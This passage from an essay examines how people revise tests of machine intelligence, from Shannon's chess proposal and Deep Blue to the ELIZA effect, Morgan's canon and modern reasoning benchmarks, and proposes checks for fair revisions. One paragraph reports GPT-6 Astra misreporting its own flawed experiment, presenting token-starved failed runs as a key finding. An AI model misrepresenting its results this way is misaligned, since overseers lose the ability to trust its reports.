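The comparison is demanding, because Owen and Bye chose a human method already known to work, and most human attempts at a new method fail too. It also covers only one published innovation. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, which suggests the models had trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out.

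Epoch's tests of models on its own everyday work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Mathematicians admired nearly the opposite in the unit distance proof, where the model kept trying one idea after another. The models and computing budgets differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of having a checker. A model may also persist more readily when it can see for itself that an argument has failed.

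Even in mathematics, a reliable check is not always enough. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how plentiful the curve's fractional solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. Anyone can confirm such a record from the listed solutions. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and left open whether ranks have any limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* treats this as a limit of the systems.

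Melanie Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody fully understands its methods. But she told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust these systems even where nobody can check the answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case where the reason was wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

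## Why the tests keep changing

After a model disproved Erdős's conjecture, a sceptic could still object that it had only combined known techniques, and ask for a fundamentally new idea. People revised their standards for machine thought in this way long before language models existed, and the best-documented case is chess.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon observed that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. He predicted that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanized or to narrow their concept of thinking.

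Shannon also described how such a machine could work. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves about 10¹²⁰. No computer can examine them all, so he proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. The program assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If its three moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 after the opponent's best replies, it plays the first.

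Douglas Hofstadter, who introduced the letter-string puzzles, predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He expected that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that this prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

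In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the match, but Hofstadter had already changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, adding that he now realized it didn't. He explained that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games. It used a far more refined version of Shannon's plan and examined about 200 million sequences of moves per second.

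Others interpreted the matches differently. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1996 he admitted that he had been wrong about the date and had underestimated brute force. But he still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it could recognize useless moves and discard them. John Searle replied that Deep Blue's success mattered no more than a pocket calculator's.

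Davis, writing between the two matches, pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer basic questions about chess, such as what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. This is a good reason to conclude that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. It also shows that Hofstadter's prediction was false, as he accepted.

### The AI effect and Tesler's theorem

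Once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. This pattern is called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up in about 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which became known as Tesler's theorem. Tesler notes in his *CV* that people usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquotation is about which programs researchers label as AI, but Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence. He thought they would also stop counting an ability as intelligence if an animal had it.

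The theorem is a joke about people's habit of revising their standards. It predicts that they will do so, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to.

In 1950 Alan Turing listed some of the things people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He wrote that people seldom supported these claims. He suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose.

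Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed such a test in 2025, and the result received little news coverage.

### Why people revise their standards

One explanation is that a test measures an ability only indirectly. People who play championship chess can also explain checkmate and learn other games, so among people, chess is a reasonable sign of wider abilities. That connection may not hold for machines or animals. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to solve arithmetic problems. *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?* describes how the horse was reacting to the faces and emotions of the people watching. Similarly,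 BERT succeeded at argument comprehension by relying on words such as "not". Once someone has found such a shortcut, it would be a mistake to keep using the old test.

Developers can also weaken the connection by training for the test. IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. Practice on public puzzles may likewise partly explain why Qwen3.5-27B did much better on the original ConceptARC than on the new version. Measuring the same ability may then require a new test.

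Another explanation is that a method looks less like thought once people know how it works. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes Turing's 1948 remark that when we can explain and predict what something does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, relied on this reaction when he published *ELIZA* (1966), a description of his conversation program. He wanted readers to see the program as a curio rather than as "intelligent", and he expected them to think they could have written it themselves.

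The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that this reaction is a poor guide. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he rejected the argument that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not intelligent. He imagined a grandmaster who unconsciously compares the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right move simply occurs to the grandmaster. If a computer made the same comparisons, everyone would see how laborious they were. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue had little intelligence, but he thought this was because it was so narrow that it couldn't discuss the game it had just won.

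McDermott's distinction applies to language models too. Evidence that a model relies on stored answers counts against its having a general rule, but the fact that it calculates probabilities doesn't.

People may also want to protect what makes them distinctive. Just before Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times editorial suggested that creativity, intuition, moral judgement or even the ability to be intimidated might set people apart from machines. It conceded that nobody knew whether these were beyond machines, "but it is nice to think that they are". MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* quotes the passage and asks why it should be nice to think so.

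The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this explanation. As Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour and morality. About 800 people then read an article about either AI or trees and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human traits higher ratings.

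But they did not rate logic or language lower, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that they would. The experiment therefore supports only part of the explanation. Progress in AI led people to put more weight on what machines lack, but not to dismiss what machines can do. The question was also about being human, which is not the same as being intelligent.

These explanations are compatible, and a person's motive for revising a test doesn't determine whether the revision is right. Someone who dislikes the idea of a thinking machine may still have found a real flaw in the test.

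### The same dispute about animals

Researchers on animal minds have argued about such standards for more than a century. In the 1890s the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Charles Darwin held that people and other animals differ mentally only in degree, a view that often relied on anecdotes. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* describes how opponents of this view used Morgan's canon to attack those anecdotes. The preference for explaining animal behavior as "just association" rather than reasoning closely resembles the preference for explaining what language models do as "just statistics".

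Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, notes that several philosophers now reject the canon as a way of choosing between explanations. They object that a "lower" process isn't more likely to be the right explanation merely because it is lower. But *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey in which more than 70% of the researchers who responded agreed that the canon was important, though their comments showed that they understood it in different ways.

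Morgan added a qualification to his canon in 1903, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes. The canon does not exclude a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has it. Causal interventions can provide such evidence for language models. Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's answer by replacing Texas with California inside the network. This gave them a reason, independent of how impressive the answer was, to credit Claude with an intermediate step.

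Monin points out that when people compared themselves with animals, they used to name language, reason and logic as what made humans distinctive. Now that they compare themselves with machines that use language and logic, they tend to name feelings and relationships, which many animals also have.

### When people credit machines with too much

Standards can also loosen, so that people credit machines with abilities they lack. Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's sentences. One rule could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" by keeping whatever followed "I am". The rule is general in a sense, since any words can follow "I am", but it only rearranges them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Users assumed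 such a reply had a purpose, and so supplied the knowledge and reasoning themselves.

SKMurphy's *Quotes for Entrepreneurs Curated in July 2026* (2026) records that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, later wrote that he had not realized how quickly a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Hofstadter named this tendency the ELIZA effect, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In 1996 Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's adviser on computers, felt the beginnings of intelligence in Deep Blue and told reporters, "You can smell it."

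The ELIZA effect is one good reason not to rely on Turing's test alone, since the test's judges are people. But the effect does not show that a system that passes lacks understanding.

Researchers can mislead themselves through the names they choose. In 1976 McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", in a passage reprinted by Quanta Magazine. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. Quanta Magazine applies his criticism to the terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought". The criticism is fair because each term suggests an answer to a disputed question, though people can also use them as plain labels, as they use "horsepower" for engines.

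The names of tests can have the same effect. Mitchell and Krakauer cite the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of language tasks on which some models equalled or surpassed people. The name implies that a high score requires humanlike understanding, but nobody had established that it did. People who claim that a model understands because it did well on one such benchmark are treating success on one task as proof of a wider ability, as Hofstadter did with chess. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that some people claim abilities for models on the grounds that the claims might eventually come true, which he calls investment rather than science.

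### Three checks for a fair revision

Moving the goalposts means replacing the standard for an ability after a system has met it. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, suggests using an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell fair revisions from unfair ones. The idea is that a revision is better if it leads to new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit observations they already had.

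By that standard, the ARC Prize Foundation did well. It described what each new test should measure, and it predicted that efficiency would keep separating people from AI, which turned out to be wrong. But Lakatos's idea applies to a line of research over many years. Three narrower questions help with a single revision:

1. **Did anyone say in advance that meeting the old standard would be enough?** Anyone who did should admit the mistake before proposing another standard.
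2. **Does the reason for the change hold whoever passed?** A shortcut is a flaw in a test whether a person, a horse or a program uses it. "It can't count, because a machine did it" is not a reason of this kind.
3. **Would people pass the new standard?** A test that most people fail can still measure reliability or expertise, but failing it does not show that a model lacks an ability that people ordinarily have.

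The table applies these questions to chess and to the eight cases.

| Case | Standard | Result | Revision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beating everyone requires general intelligence | Deep Blue beat Kasparov by search | Chess does not require thought | Fair, and Hofstadter admitted his mistake |
| New commands | Recombine familiar words as people do | A meta-trained network matched people's scores | Handle new phrases and rule lengths too | Probably fair, but nobody has tested people on the new phrases |
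| Small networks | Predict new examples | Nearly perfect for sums, Othello and orbits | Have a coherent model that transfers to new tasks | Fair for claims about world models, too strict for abstraction in general |
| Letter strings | Solve new analogies without training on them | GPT-3 did better than students | Apply the same rules in unfamiliar alphabets | Fair, since adults do equally well on simple puzzles |
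| ARC-AGI | Solve puzzles with unfamiliar rules | Models scored above 95% on all three versions | A fourth version, due in 2027 | Fair for the earlier changes, too early to judge the fourth version |
| ConceptARC | Draw the correct grid | o3 slightly outscored people in text | State the intended rule too | Fair against shortcuts, unfair to other general rules |
| Tower of Hanoi | Write out every move correctly | Reasoning models failed on long solutions | Accept a correct plan or program instead | Partly fair, but does not explain the river-crossing failures |
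| Written steps | Write sensible steps before the answer | Many steps had little effect on the answer | Show that the steps help to produce the answer | Fair for trusting the steps, unfair as a condition for reasoning |
| Unit distance problem | Prove something that no text contained | A model disproved the conjecture | Invent a fundamentally new technique | Unfair as a test of reasoning |

The change to the letter-string test has the best support, because researchers also gave people the altered task. Hodel and West's reason for shuffling the alphabet applies equally to people, since a person who could continue only the ordinary alphabet would not have a general concept of "next".

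Vafa and colleagues' test for small networks shows why the third question matters. Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately without a law of force, so he would have failed it. The test is a good way to find out whether a network has learned Newton's law. But it would be absurd to conclude from his failure that Kepler had formed no abstractions, and it is no more reasonable to conclude that about a network that fails.

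In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, it was the models' defenders who wanted a different standard, after the models failed. They argued that models slip when writing out long lists of moves, as people do. Apple's researchers had also designed the test to measure more than careful copying. But a defender who accepts either a program or a written list of moves, whichever the model gets right, has made the test impossible to fail.

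The demand for a fundamentally new technique fails the third question most clearly. Few mathematicians ever invent one, and nobody concludes that the others can't reason. Inventing one is a reasonable standard for great originality, and according to Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof, a model has since met it too.

### Turning "just statistics" into a prediction

No test result could count against some versions of the sceptical view. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* argues that when a calculator does arithmetic, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, and that we should conclude the same about chess when Deep Blue plays it. This is convincing for calculators because we have other reasons to think they have no minds. As a general rule, though, it would imply that whatever a machine does requires no mind, including proving theorems and holding conversations.

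Defenders of "it is just statistics" can avoid refutation in the same way if they expand "statistics" after each success to include whatever the model did. Mitchell and Krakauer come close to this when they suggest that any test might contain subtle correlations that let a very large model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. This is a reasonable warning about scores, but if it holds for every possible test, no score can count against it. They also call for methods that examine mechanisms, which could test the claim without relying on scores, and they ask whether correlations that produced abilities equivalent to human understanding should still be called "spurious".

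A claim that nothing could count against also loses any support from the evidence in its favour. This follows from the usual rule for updating on evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(result | general rule) / P(result | pattern matching)

Suppose a model with a general rule has a 70% chance of scoring above 80% on problems in a shuffled alphabet, and a model that only matches patterns has a 10% chance. A score above 80% then multiplies the odds that a model has a general rule, rather than only matching patterns, by 7. A lower score multiplies them by 30/90, or one third. If a sceptic later decides that pattern matching would also produce a high score 70% of the time, both results multiply the odds by 1, so neither is evidence for or against the sceptic's view.

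The same applies to enthusiasts who count every success as reasoning and blame every failure on the harness, the prompt or an obsolete model. Bubeck's reply to Apple avoids this because anyone with access to models from GPT-5.5 onwards can check his claim that they do not have the problem.

To make "just statistics" testable, a sceptic has to say what the model relies on and what should happen when that is removed. Kambhampati, for example, claimed that GPT-4 relied on familiar names in planning problems. Renaming the objects ruined GPT-4's performance but later made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which suggests that Gemini relied less on the names.

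The prediction should also include a human comparison and a number. On simple letter-string problems, adults did about equally well with the Latin alphabet and with made-up symbols, while GPT-4o's score fell by 37 points. A sceptic could predict that current reasoning models, working without code, will lose at least 20 points when symbols replace the letters. Someone who thinks these models have a general concept of succession could predict a loss of less than 5 points. Nobody has published the results, so both could commit to their predictions in advance.
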